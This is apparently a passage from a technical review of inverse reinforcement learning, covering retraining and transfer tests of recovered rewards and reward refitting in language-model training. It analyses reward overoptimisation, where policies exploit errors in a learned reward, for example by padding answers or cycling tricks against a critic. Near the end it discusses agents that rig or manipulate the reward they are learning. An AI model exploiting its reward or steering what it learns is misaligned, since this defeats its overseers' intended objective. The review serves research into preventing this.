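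Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the demonstrator moves its policy parameters along the gradient of its expected return, without an entropy term. Its performance may sometimes get worse. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each step is a linear function of the weights, so the observer can find the weights by least squares.

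The least-squares problem has a unique solution if its matrix has full rank. The matrix lacks full rank whenever the features can express a constant or a shaping term, since neither affects the gradient, so here too the reward's form has to remove the ambiguity. The observer also needs to know the learning rates. If it has to estimate them, it can't recover the scale of the reward, because doubling every learning rate and halving the reward gives the same learning steps. Ramponi and colleagues' error bound falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories per policy, while observing more learning steps reduces only part of the bound.

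The same evidence can imply very different rewards under the two rules. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-action world moves from choosing left 50 per cent of the time to 59 per cent. If it took a gradient step on its log-odds with a learning rate of 1, its reward favours left by 1.39. If it made a soft improvement with an entropy weight of 1, its reward favours left by only 0.35.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient assumption but represent the reward with a neural network. They assume the demonstrator uses REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, with a small, known learning rate. The observer sees only states and actions, so it groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and fits one policy to each. Larger bundles reduce sampling noise but mix data from different policies. The paper's error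 bound includes both effects, but it applies only to the fitted policies, not to the reward. The reward is inferred from the differences between those policies, which are small and hard to measure when the learning rate is small.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does not require the observer to know the demonstrator's learning rule. It assumes only that the demonstrator has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed policy goes to zero. An observer who predicts that the demonstrator's latest action is the best one then does nearly as well as the demonstrator. But no method can guarantee that its error about the reward values shrinks. For example, a demonstrator that always goes left has no regret whether going right is worth slightly less or far less, so its actions don't reveal the size of the difference.

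Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a demonstrator that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. If those estimates converge to the true values, then in a one-state problem, an observer who fixes the sum of the reward values can recover them from how often the demonstrator takes each action. This method averages over the learning period and does not use the direction of improvement.

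### Why the learner's own changes are not evidence

The true reward drives the improvement of a demonstrator who is still learning, so inverting that improvement recovers the true reward. The learner inside an adversarial method also produces a sequence of improving policies, but it is improving on the fitted reward, so the same inversion recovers only what the discriminator supplied.

In the two-action world, the 90/10 learner went left 31 per cent of the time after being trained to convergence on the log-ratio reward. Applying Jacq and colleagues' formula to this change in policy recovers exactly the reward the learner was trained on, which favours right by 0.81. The expert's true reward, however, favours left by 1.39.

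## Tests that train a new policy on the recovered reward

Changes in a learner's policy give evidence only about the reward it was given, so testing the recovered reward requires training a new agent on it. In the experiments below, researchers hid the true reward of a simulated task from the method, then used that true reward to score the new agents.

### The protocol and what it measures

The test has four steps:

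1. Stop the inverse reinforcement learning run and freeze its reward.
2. Discard the learner and start a new policy from random weights.
3. Train the new policy to convergence on the frozen reward, without demonstrations.
4. Measure the new policy's return under the true reward.

Training a new policy on the recovered reward in the original environment tests whether the reward is stationary. Training one after the dynamics change tests transfer, but only to that one changed environment. Neither test shows that the recovered reward equals the true one, because a shaped reward that depends on the state and next state would pass both. Comparing returns is also a slightly weaker check than the definition of stationarity requires, since two agents can behave differently and earn the same return.

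Interpreting the result requires two other scores. The score of an agent trained on the true reward with the same algorithm shows how much that algorithm can achieve. The old learner's score is also needed, because a new agent is unlikely to match an expert that the old learner never matched.

The usual benchmark score is the learner's own return, which doesn't measure stationarity or transfer. The learner was trained on a sequence of rewards, and only the last one remains, so that reward can be much better or worse than the learner's return would indicate.

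### AIRL's changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer in their random world with 16 states, where the true reward is 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. They kept each learned reward, drew new transition probabilities and computed a new policy by soft value iteration. The policy computed from the state-only reward performed as well as the one computed from the true reward, while the policy from the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. Soft value iteration finds the soft-optimal policy directly, so poor training cannot explain the difference.

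In the first of two harder tests, a point agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right after the reward had been learned. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on state-action rewards followed the old route, which was now blocked.

In the second test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs of the simulated four-legged ant, so it had to find a new way to move forwards. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn towards the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs.

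| What ran on the disabled ant | Mean return, five runs |
|---|---|
| New agent, true reward | 315.5 |
| New agent, AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New agent, GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

AIRL's state-only reward produced 41 per cent of the return that the true reward did. The last two rows are poor comparisons because GAN-GCL had already failed to imitate the expert on the normal ant, and the GAIL result comes from running an old policy in a new body, which does not test GAIL's reward. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ mainly in whether the reward can depend on the action. The state-action version did not move the ant forwards.

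In the original environments, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's imitation score from 1,239 to 1,089 on the normal ant and from 1,840 to 892 on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

### f-IRL's retraining ratios

Ni and colleagues also ran the test in the original environment. They learned each reward from one expert trajectory, then trained a new agent on it from scratch with soft actor-critic. The table shows returns as a share of the expert's, with f-IRL's figures averaged over its three divergences.

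| Task | f-IRL learner | New agent, f-IRL reward | Maximum entropy learner | New agent, maximum entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

New agents trained on the recovered rewards did about as well as the learners, and did better on the ant task. The maximum entropy learner scored only 0.54 there, but a new agent trained on its reward scored 0.79. The learner had apparently not finished optimising its own reward, so its imitation score understated how good the reward was.

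The maximum entropy results are good evidence for policy-independent objectives in general. Ni and colleagues used that method as a baseline, so they had no reason to favour it, and new policies trained on its rewards did about as well as those trained on rewards from their own method.

Their result for AIRL is much weaker evidence about the kind of reward the method learns, because AIRL barely imitated the expert in their experiments. A new agent trained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03 on Half Cheetah, but AIRL's own learner had reached only 0.19. On the other three tasks the learner scored 0.01 or less, so they did not test its rewards. They had also replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic and used one demonstration, where Fu and colleagues had used 50.

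For the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report 141.1 for f-IRL, 145.5 for the maximum entropy method, 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. The AIRL and true-reward figures match the AIRL paper exactly, so they probably come from it. The table also lists −29.9 for GAIL, but that is GAIL's maze score in the AIRL paper, where its ant score is −58.8. Correcting this does not change the ranking. But if the AIRL figure is from the earlier paper, the 11-point gap between f-IRL and AIRL should be given little weight, because it compares agents trained with different algorithms.

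Ni and colleagues inspected GAIL's final discriminator in one small task, where a point agent starts in the corner of a square room and should visit every part equally often. The f-IRL and maximum entropy rewards increased with distance from the starting corner, which encourages the agent to spread out. The GAIL and f-MAX discriminators had a different pattern that does not produce even coverage.

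### Rewards that fail where they were learned

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) trained new agents on the final reward of a GAIL-style method that had imitated well, which none of the experiments above did. The method was GAIL with recent improvements that stabilise training, and it was given 100 expert trajectories. On Ant, a new agent trained on the final reward earned a negative return in the original environment. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, new agents stopped improving well before they reached a good level.

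The dynamics had not changed and the discriminator took only states as input, so the reward could not have encoded the old effects of actions. The remaining explanation is the problem described earlier, that a saved discriminator is unreliable in the states where a new agent starts.

Sapora and colleagues propose three main remedies:

- **A buffer** keeps trajectories from every past policy, and the discriminator trains on all of them.
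- **An ensemble** of five discriminators, each paired with its own learner, supplies the average of their outputs as the reward.
- **Random resets** occasionally replace a learner with an untrained one, less often as training goes on.

The two-action world illustrates why resets could matter more than the buffer. Suppose the learner has reached the expert's 80/20 split. A log-ratio reward fitted to that learner alone is the same for left and right. If half the stored data come from an earlier 50/50 learner, the mixture is 65/35 and the reward favours left by 0.77. If the earlier learner was at 90/10, the mixture is 85/15 and the reward favours right by 0.35. So a buffer helps only if past learners chose left less often than the expert does. Resets keep adding near-random behaviour, and against a 50/50 learner the log ratio gives the true reward difference of 1.39. In worlds with more states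 the match is only approximate, and EvIL's discriminator uses a different loss, so the example does not predict the size of the effect.

The published ablation agrees. It gives the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on the states that the learner visited.

| Version, with five learners | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|
| Basic method | 0.14 |
| Basic method with a larger reward network | −0.02 |
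| Basic method with the buffer | 0.43 |
| Basic method with resets | 0.63 |
| All remedies | 0.67 |
| All remedies except resets | 0.25 |

Resets alone achieve nearly the full improvement. A larger network makes the result worse, so the basic method's problem was not that its network was too small to represent the reward. The remedies' effects do not simply add up, since the buffer alone does better than the buffer combined with every other remedy except resets.

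Correlation is generally a risky measure of recovery. In the two-state world, the shaped reward from the first section produces exactly the right behaviour, but its correlation with the true reward is −0.71 if all four steps count equally. The rewards in these tests depend only on the state, which rules out most shaping and makes the correlations more informative. However, they cover only states that the learner visited, and a new agent will also visit others.

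With the remedies in place, new agents did much better, but they learned slowly on Walker and the ant. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a potential-shaping term to the frozen reward. They found the potential by evolution, trying many random variations and moving towards those that made a new agent learn fastest. With this term, new agents matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid.

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the gain came from easier training and not from a more accurate estimate of what the expert wanted. A low retraining score can therefore mean that the reward is hard to optimise, even if its optimal policy is right. The opposite error is less likely, because a reward that favours the wrong behaviour will rarely produce a high score.

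The search used 64 variations in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that this uses more interaction with the environment than it saves, unless there is a simulator that takes little compute to run.

They also tested transfer in two ways. In one test, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. In the other, they varied the lengths of the robot's limbs and the range of its joints. New agents trained on the shaped reward did better than both a copied policy and agents trained on the unshaped reward. The copied policy did particularly badly when the limbs changed.

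### Better imitation with worse transfer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied the policy optimiser in AIRL. With soft actor-critic, the learner improved faster than with proximal policy optimization and nearly matched the expert's performance. If better imitation indicated a better recovered reward, soft actor-critic should also have produced the better reward.

Soft actor-critic produced a worse reward than proximal policy optimization. Each reward was transferred to changed environments (three pairs of mazes and two altered ants), where new agents were trained on it with each optimiser. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic did poorly whichever optimiser trained the new agent. The best results came from learning the reward with proximal policy optimization and training the new agent with soft actor-critic, and they were close to those of an agent trained on the true reward.

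The paper's explanation, that soft actor-critic's entropy term contaminates the reward, does not hold up, as discussed in the section on identifying rewards. The experimental result may still be right, but the comparison covers only the changed environments, so we can't tell whether the soft actor-critic reward failed because the dynamics changed or would have failed in the original environment too.

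A second experiment bears more directly on whether the reward keeps changing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues saved six versions of the reward late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze and between 9 and 10 million on the ant. They chose those ranges because they judged that the reward had been learned by then, and they note that on the ant it was still changing after 4 million steps. All six versions transferred consistently well, but this result covers only the end of training. It fits the earlier analysis of AIRL, in which the dependence on the learner fades as the learner's state visits approach the expert's.

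### TRIRL's training, retraining and transfer scores

Diwan and colleagues provide the most complete comparison, reporting the learner's score, the retraining score and the transfer score side by side. They tuned every method separately for each task, averaged results over 20 random seeds, and trained new agents with proximal policy optimization on seeds not used in the original run. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

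Two of the four transfer tasks are the flipped maze and the disabled ant from the AIRL paper. The other two modify Half Cheetah's environment, one with a headwind of 5 metres per second and the other with gravity reduced to the level on Mars.

| Task | TRIRL learner | TRIRL retrained | TRIRL transferred | AIRL learner | AIRL retrained | AIRL transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
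| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 wind, 0.30 Mars | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 wind, −0.10 Mars |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

On the ant, AIRL's score falls from 0.59 to 0.10 when a new agent is trained on the recovered reward, and TRIRL's falls from 0.91 to 0.63. Because the two learners started from different levels, it helps to compare the share of the learner's score that the new agents kept. TRIRL's agents kept 95 per cent in the maze, 84 per cent on Half Cheetah, 73 per cent on Hopper and 69 per cent on the ant. AIRL's kept 78 per cent in the maze but only about a fifth on the three robots.

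The Hopper results are the most convincing. AIRL imitated the expert better than TRIRL (0.68 against 0.49), but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored much lower than one trained on TRIRL's (0.12 against 0.36). Poor imitation cannot explain AIRL's low retraining score on Hopper, though it could in f-IRL's experiments.

Even so, TRIRL falls short of its theory, under which a new agent should keep all of the learner's score if the policy steps are exact. The 31 per cent lost on the ant must come from the approximations, such as the network that replaces the full sum of past classifiers, or from the difficulty of training a new agent.

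Diwan and colleagues also tested NEAR, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers. NEAR fits a reward to the demonstrations before any learner exists, so its training and retraining scores are the same by definition. They were 0.28 in the maze, 0.46 on the ant, 0.09 on Half Cheetah and 0.22 on Hopper. Agents trained on this reward fall far short of the expert, so keeping the reward fixed is not enough to make it a good one. Diwan and colleagues attribute NEAR's weakness to needing more demonstrations than the 30 or so available here.

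The averages don't show how much results varied between runs. Only a fraction of the baselines' seeds reached any meaningful performance. AIRL's transfer score in the maze was 0.06 with a reported spread of 0.64, which suggests a mixture of successes and bad failures.

#### Why the ant transferred better than it retrained

For both methods, the ant's transfer score is higher than its retraining score. If the same reward and training procedure produced both, the reward worked better on an ant with two disabled legs than on the normal ant it was learned from. Part of the reason may be the scale, since the transfer column uses an expert for the disabled ant, and that expert earns 4,377, compared with 5,391 for the normal ant's expert. A crawling gait may also be easier to learn than a fast run.

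Another possible reason is a difference in the reward models. For these tests, Diwan and colleagues evaluated a variant of TRIRL whose reward is linear in features computed by an encoder. They do not make clear whether the retraining scores come from the same variant. The learner's scores are lower than TRIRL's best results elsewhere in the paper, for example 0.49 compared with 0.81 on Hopper, so the training column may come from a restricted version too.

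The features bring in knowledge about the task. For a walking humanoid, for example, Diwan and colleagues suggest the body's speed, the height of the torso and the cost of the actions. A designer who picks such features has already ruled out most false rewards, including many shaped ones. The transfer scores therefore reflect both TRIRL and the choice of features, so they do not show how well TRIRL's reward would transfer without that choice.

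Diwan and colleagues say that methods such as AIRL cannot use features in this way because they need the expert's states and actions. This is a limitation for motion-capture data, which lack actions. But the demonstrations for these robots came from trained policies whose actions were available, and AIRL's formula allows its reward term to take the same features as input. An AIRL baseline with those features would have been a fairer comparison. Diwan and colleagues also describe both a state-only and a state-action version of AIRL without saying which one they retrained.

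### How far the scores depend on who runs the test

Four of these papers report AIRL's imitation scores as numbers, and the scores vary widely. The table gives the learner's score as a share of the expert's. Diwan and colleagues also subtract the random policy's return, which makes little difference here.

| Experimenters | AIRL on the ant | AIRL on Half Cheetah | Expert's return on Half Cheetah |
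|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1,811 |
| Ni and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.19 | 12,427 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.18 | 12,266 |
| Diwan and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 | 5,050 |

AIRL did best in its inventors' own tests. Those tests also used the weakest expert, whose return was about a seventh of the strongest expert's, and a slow runner may be easier to copy than a fast one. The studies differed too in the number of demonstrations, the policy optimiser and the version of each task.

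f-IRL also did much worse when Chen and colleagues reran it. Ni and colleagues report that it reached between 0.63 and 0.82 of the expert's return on the ant with one trajectory, depending on the divergence, and at least 0.93 on Half Cheetah. Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations and kept the original settings except for the batch sizes and the number of training steps. Their f-IRL learner earned 980 on the ant, or 0.17 of the expert's return, and about zero on Half Cheetah. If changes this small can make a method fail at imitation, a retraining test may also fail more because of the settings than because of the objective.

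Raw returns can't be compared across papers either. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on the true reward had a return of 315.5 in the AIRL paper and 4,377 in the TRIRL paper. TRIRL's transfer score of 0.89 corresponds to a return of about 3,900, which doesn't show that its reward is 30 times better than the one in the AIRL paper.

Scores can also be inflated when an episode ends as soon as the agent falls, because a positive reward then favours staying upright, as in the Hopper example from the first section. To limit this effect, Diwan and colleagues made every method learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. Half Cheetah episodes don't end early, so agents can't raise their score just by surviving, and AIRL's retrained agents scored lowest there.

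Restricting rewards to states or chosen features helps in many of these experiments, partly because the tasks' aims, running forwards or reaching a goal, depend mostly on the state. The same restriction would be a disadvantage if the expert cared strongly about which actions it took, but these benchmarks contain no such expert.

Nearly every paper also tests its authors' own method and finds it the best. Chen and colleagues give the weakest evidence of transfer, which consists of pictures of a simulated lunar lander that usually lands in added wind but sometimes fails. The most trustworthy results are those that did not favor the authors' method, such as AIRL's better imitation on Hopper and the finding that retraining on the maximum entropy baseline's reward worked as well as retraining on f-IRL's.

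A more direct test would save the reward at many points in one run and train a new agent on each saved reward in the original environment. It would do this for both policy-dependent and policy-independent methods, using the same optimiser and reward inputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues came closest with their six saved rewards, but they tested only one method, used altered environments, and took the rewards from only the last part of training.

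## Why some systems refit the reward to the policy on purpose

A retraining test evaluates the reward that remains when training ends. Many language model developers never use that reward again, because they only want the trained policy. They need the reward to be accurate only on the outputs the policy currently produces, and refitting it to those outputs is a direct way to achieve this.

### How a fixed reward goes wrong

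A learned reward is reliable only near its training data. Optimising a policy against it moves the policy away from those data and towards outputs whose learned reward is too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, known as overoptimisation, in which the learned reward almost always keeps rising but the true reward improves only for a while and then often falls.

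Suppose a language model gives good answers 60 per cent of the time, poor answers 39 per cent and long, padded answers 1 per cent, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A sample of 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no padded ones, so a reward fitted to that sample could easily be wrong about them. Say the fitted reward is 3 for padded answers and correct for the other two kinds.

Developers usually limit how far the policy moves from the starting model by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the policy's KL divergence from that model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is then its starting probability times exp(reward/weight), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

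| Penalty weight | Padded answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 1.87 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

A little optimisation helps, because the reward scores good and poor answers correctly. More optimisation mostly exploits the error. But by the third row nearly half the answers are padded, so a new sample would contain many of them. If refitting corrects their score to −1, the same penalty weight of 0.5 gives a true reward of 0.92.

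In this example, the correct reward stays the same after refitting. A padded answer is worth −1 whichever policy wrote it, and the policy affects only which answers get measured. A discriminator's correct output, however, depends on the policy as well as the answer, so it can change as the policy changes.

### Refitting to new preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The iterated version repeats all three steps with answers from the latest policy.

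Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of this repetition. They replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled the comparisons and scored the trained policies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

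With the first round's reward, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but with the fourth round's reward it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the preferences from all four rounds worked best. The source of the data matters as well as the amount, because a reward fitted only to the newest round's preferences, with no more data than the first round's reward, also avoided the collapse. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

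This study did test its refitted rewards on a restarted policy. In the most reliable variant, each round discarded the policy and restarted from the original fine-tuned model, and the results improved from round to round. This test is easier than the retraining described earlier, which started from random weights, but the reward was still useful to a policy other than the ones that had supplied its data. Continuing from the previous policy was riskier. In one such variant, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

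The gold model gives a pair of answers the same label whichever policy wrote them. The data from every round are therefore evidence for the same reward, unlike the data used to train a discriminator.

### Refitting a discriminator to a language model

When the only evidence is a set of expert outputs, nobody labels the policy's new answers, but a discriminator can supply the reward. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, from the teacher's text alone. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's and uses those scores as the student's reward.

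They compared this with a frozen discriminator. The student first trained to copy the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained a discriminator against that student for two passes, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, or word pieces, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 on the main test set. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

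On that test set, another language model scored a 7-billion-parameter student at 48.7 before training, 49.2 after plain copying and 50.8 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. GAD did not entirely remove the drift in length, as the student's answers still grew from 345 tokens to 414. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

The frozen discriminator probably failed for two reasons. Like any learned reward, it was unreliable on answers unlike those of the early student it was fitted to. But even an exact discriminator fitted to that student would have been the wrong reward to optimise hard. In the two-action world, training on the exact log ratio against a 50/50 learner gives the expert's policy only if the KL penalty has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, the learner goes left about a million times for every time it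 goes right.

The comparison therefore shows that a discriminator fitted to one early policy makes a poor fixed reward. It provides little evidence about fixed rewards from policy-independent objectives, which Ye and colleagues did not test. They also do not report testing the final discriminator on a fresh student.

#### Keeping some of the old comparisons

Refitting only to the newest outputs can also make the discriminator worse at detecting mistakes that the student has stopped making but could make again. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of 4,096 recent ones. The amount of discriminator training stayed the same, and the student still trained only on its own new answers.

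This raised the average score on four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, across two students and three judges. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The experiments also provide an independent check on GAD, which beat plain copying by 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge.

Ma and colleagues prove that the best discriminator score is again a log density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding old answers to the comparison data changes the ratio's denominator. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and the current student 20 per cent. The exact reward is 2.77 higher for A than for the alternative. If half the comparison data come from earlier students that gave A half the time, the gap shrinks to 2.01.

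This makes the reward steadier, but still not a fixed description of what the teacher prefers. The pool covers only about 16 training steps, whereas the buffer in EvIL kept trajectories from every past policy. Ma and colleagues' error analysis also measures error against the exact reward for the current student, which changes whenever the student does. By this standard, old comparisons add bias, so they are worth using only if they reduce the error from noise by more than the bias they add. Ma and colleagues did not test the reward on a fresh student either.

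### Critics that learn alongside a reasoning model

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied adversarial training to tasks where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic compares each answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie.

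RARO's derivation starts from maximum likelihood and, like ML-IRL, uses the current policy's answers in place of the soft-optimal policy's. But it covers only a critic that judges one answer at a time. The paired comparison and the tie option were added later to stabilise training, so the derivation does not show that RARO's final critic is a maximum likelihood reward.

| Task and model size | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | Trained with an answer checker |
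|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

These are strong results for learning from demonstrations, but they do not isolate the benefit of refitting, because Cai and colleagues did not compare RARO with a frozen critic. Their most relevant experiment removed the buffer of past answers, which normally supplies half of the critic's training examples. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as with plain copying. Without the buffer, the policy cycled through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. A reward that follows the policy too closely can therefore be exploited as well.

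Cai and colleagues reused the critic after training to choose among 16 answers from its own policy in a knockout tournament. This raised the largest model's accuracy in mathematics from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. They did not train a new policy on the critic, and they warn that it may prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

#### A reward for each step of reasoning

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used AIRL's discriminator to score individual reasoning steps. The policy trained this way averaged 55.3 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks. Policies trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but with two fixed reward models that other groups had fitted to labelled steps, averaged 46.9 and 50.7 per cent. The reward models also differed in their training data and underlying language models, so fixing the reward may not explain the whole gap. AIRL-S's training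 objective also gave half its weight to whether the final answer was correct.

AIRL-S has no separate expert in its main experiments. Its reference solutions are the policy's own correct ones, which it collects and refreshes during training. Its stated reward is log D − log(1 − D), the log density ratio, whereas Fu and colleagues keep only f. This gives the dependence on the policy a useful meaning. If the reference set contained exactly the current policy's correct solutions, the exact reward for a partial solution would be

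log( chance of success from here / chance of success at the start )

If the policy solves a question 40 per cent of the time, a first step that raises that chance to 80 per cent would get a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it to 10 per cent would get −1.39. These chances change as the policy improves, so a reward meant to guide the current policy should change too.

Jin and colleagues also used the saved reward to choose among 64 solutions from each of four language models, where it beat two other reward models by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 points. This shows that the reward is useful on other models' outputs, but they did not train a fresh policy on it. Training would be a harder test because choosing one of 64 samples can move a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 64, about 4.2, far below the 200 at which Wolf and colleagues saw the gold score turn negative.

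### When an agent can steer what it learns

In all these systems, the policy's outputs influence the reward it trains on next. The main theoretical objection from alignment research is that an agent could exploit this influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. If the agent plans ahead, it can gain by doing well under the reward it learns, or by making sure it learns a reward that is easy to satisfy.

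The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward, because banking is assumed to be easier. The child would therefore prefer to hear "banker".

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process might meet:

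- It is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or its probabilities, and the agent's actions affect only what it finds out about those facts.

Whether the child's learning process meets them depends on what the child knows about the parents.

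| What the parents will say | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Always banker | Always doctor | Riggable |

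In the first row, the parents' shared opinion determines the right career, and the child can learn it by asking either one. In the second, the parents sometimes disagree, and the career then depends on which parent the child asks. The child can't predict which parent will favour banking, so the average stays the same, but no fact about the world determines the right career when they disagree. In the third row, the child chooses its own reward.

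Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It does so to change which reward function applies, even though asking the father would have earned 1 more under either function if that function were fixed.

A riggable agent may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked them, it used the average of the two reward functions. It went straight for the banker's money without asking. It valued this choice at 4.9, but the choice scored −0.1 under the doctor reward.

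Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still let an agent manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. If it can reverse the reward before the toss, it will, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A reward for a white win and a reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is still unriggable.

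Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent could pursue the reward that someone would have written on a note in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. Forging the note would not help it learn what the person would have written. The disadvantage is that people must settle much of the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it.

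### How a discriminator's dependence differs

The literal definition of "riggable" also covers a discriminator's reward, because different learners lead to different rewards. But in GAIL and GAD, the learner changes only the sample that the discriminator compares with the expert's data, not the expert's data itself. Anyone who distrusts the final discriminator can still apply maximum likelihood to the same demonstrations. By contrast, an agent that persuades its raters to change their minds damages the evidence itself, which a better objective cannot repair.

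The other systems fall between these cases. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy affected which answers the gold model labelled but not how it judged them, which is like choosing which facts to look up. Human raters might be easier to sway than the gold model. AIRL-S's policy supplies its own reference solutions, but checking that their final answers are correct limits how far the policy can shift the standard.

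The incentives also differ. When Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans, it considers how its actions will affect what it learns. The learner in a standard adversarial method treats each round's reward as fixed, so its updates do not favour actions for their effect on the next discriminator.

The two-action world shows what such planning could gain. Suppose each round's reward is the exact log ratio of the expert's action probabilities to those of the previous round's policy. A learner that always matches the expert's 80/20 split earns zero. One that alternates between 90/10 and 50/50 earns 0.33 in each 90/10 round and 0.29 in each 50/50 round, because it always shifts towards the action it chose less often than the expert did in the previous round, and it could do this forever without imitating the expert.

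Fitting the discriminator to an equal mixture of the two policies removes the gain from alternating. The learner then averages −0.03 per round when it alternates, so it would do better by matching the expert. When Cai and colleagues removed RARO's buffer, its policy fell into a similar cycle, even though RARO's training did not reward planning across rounds.
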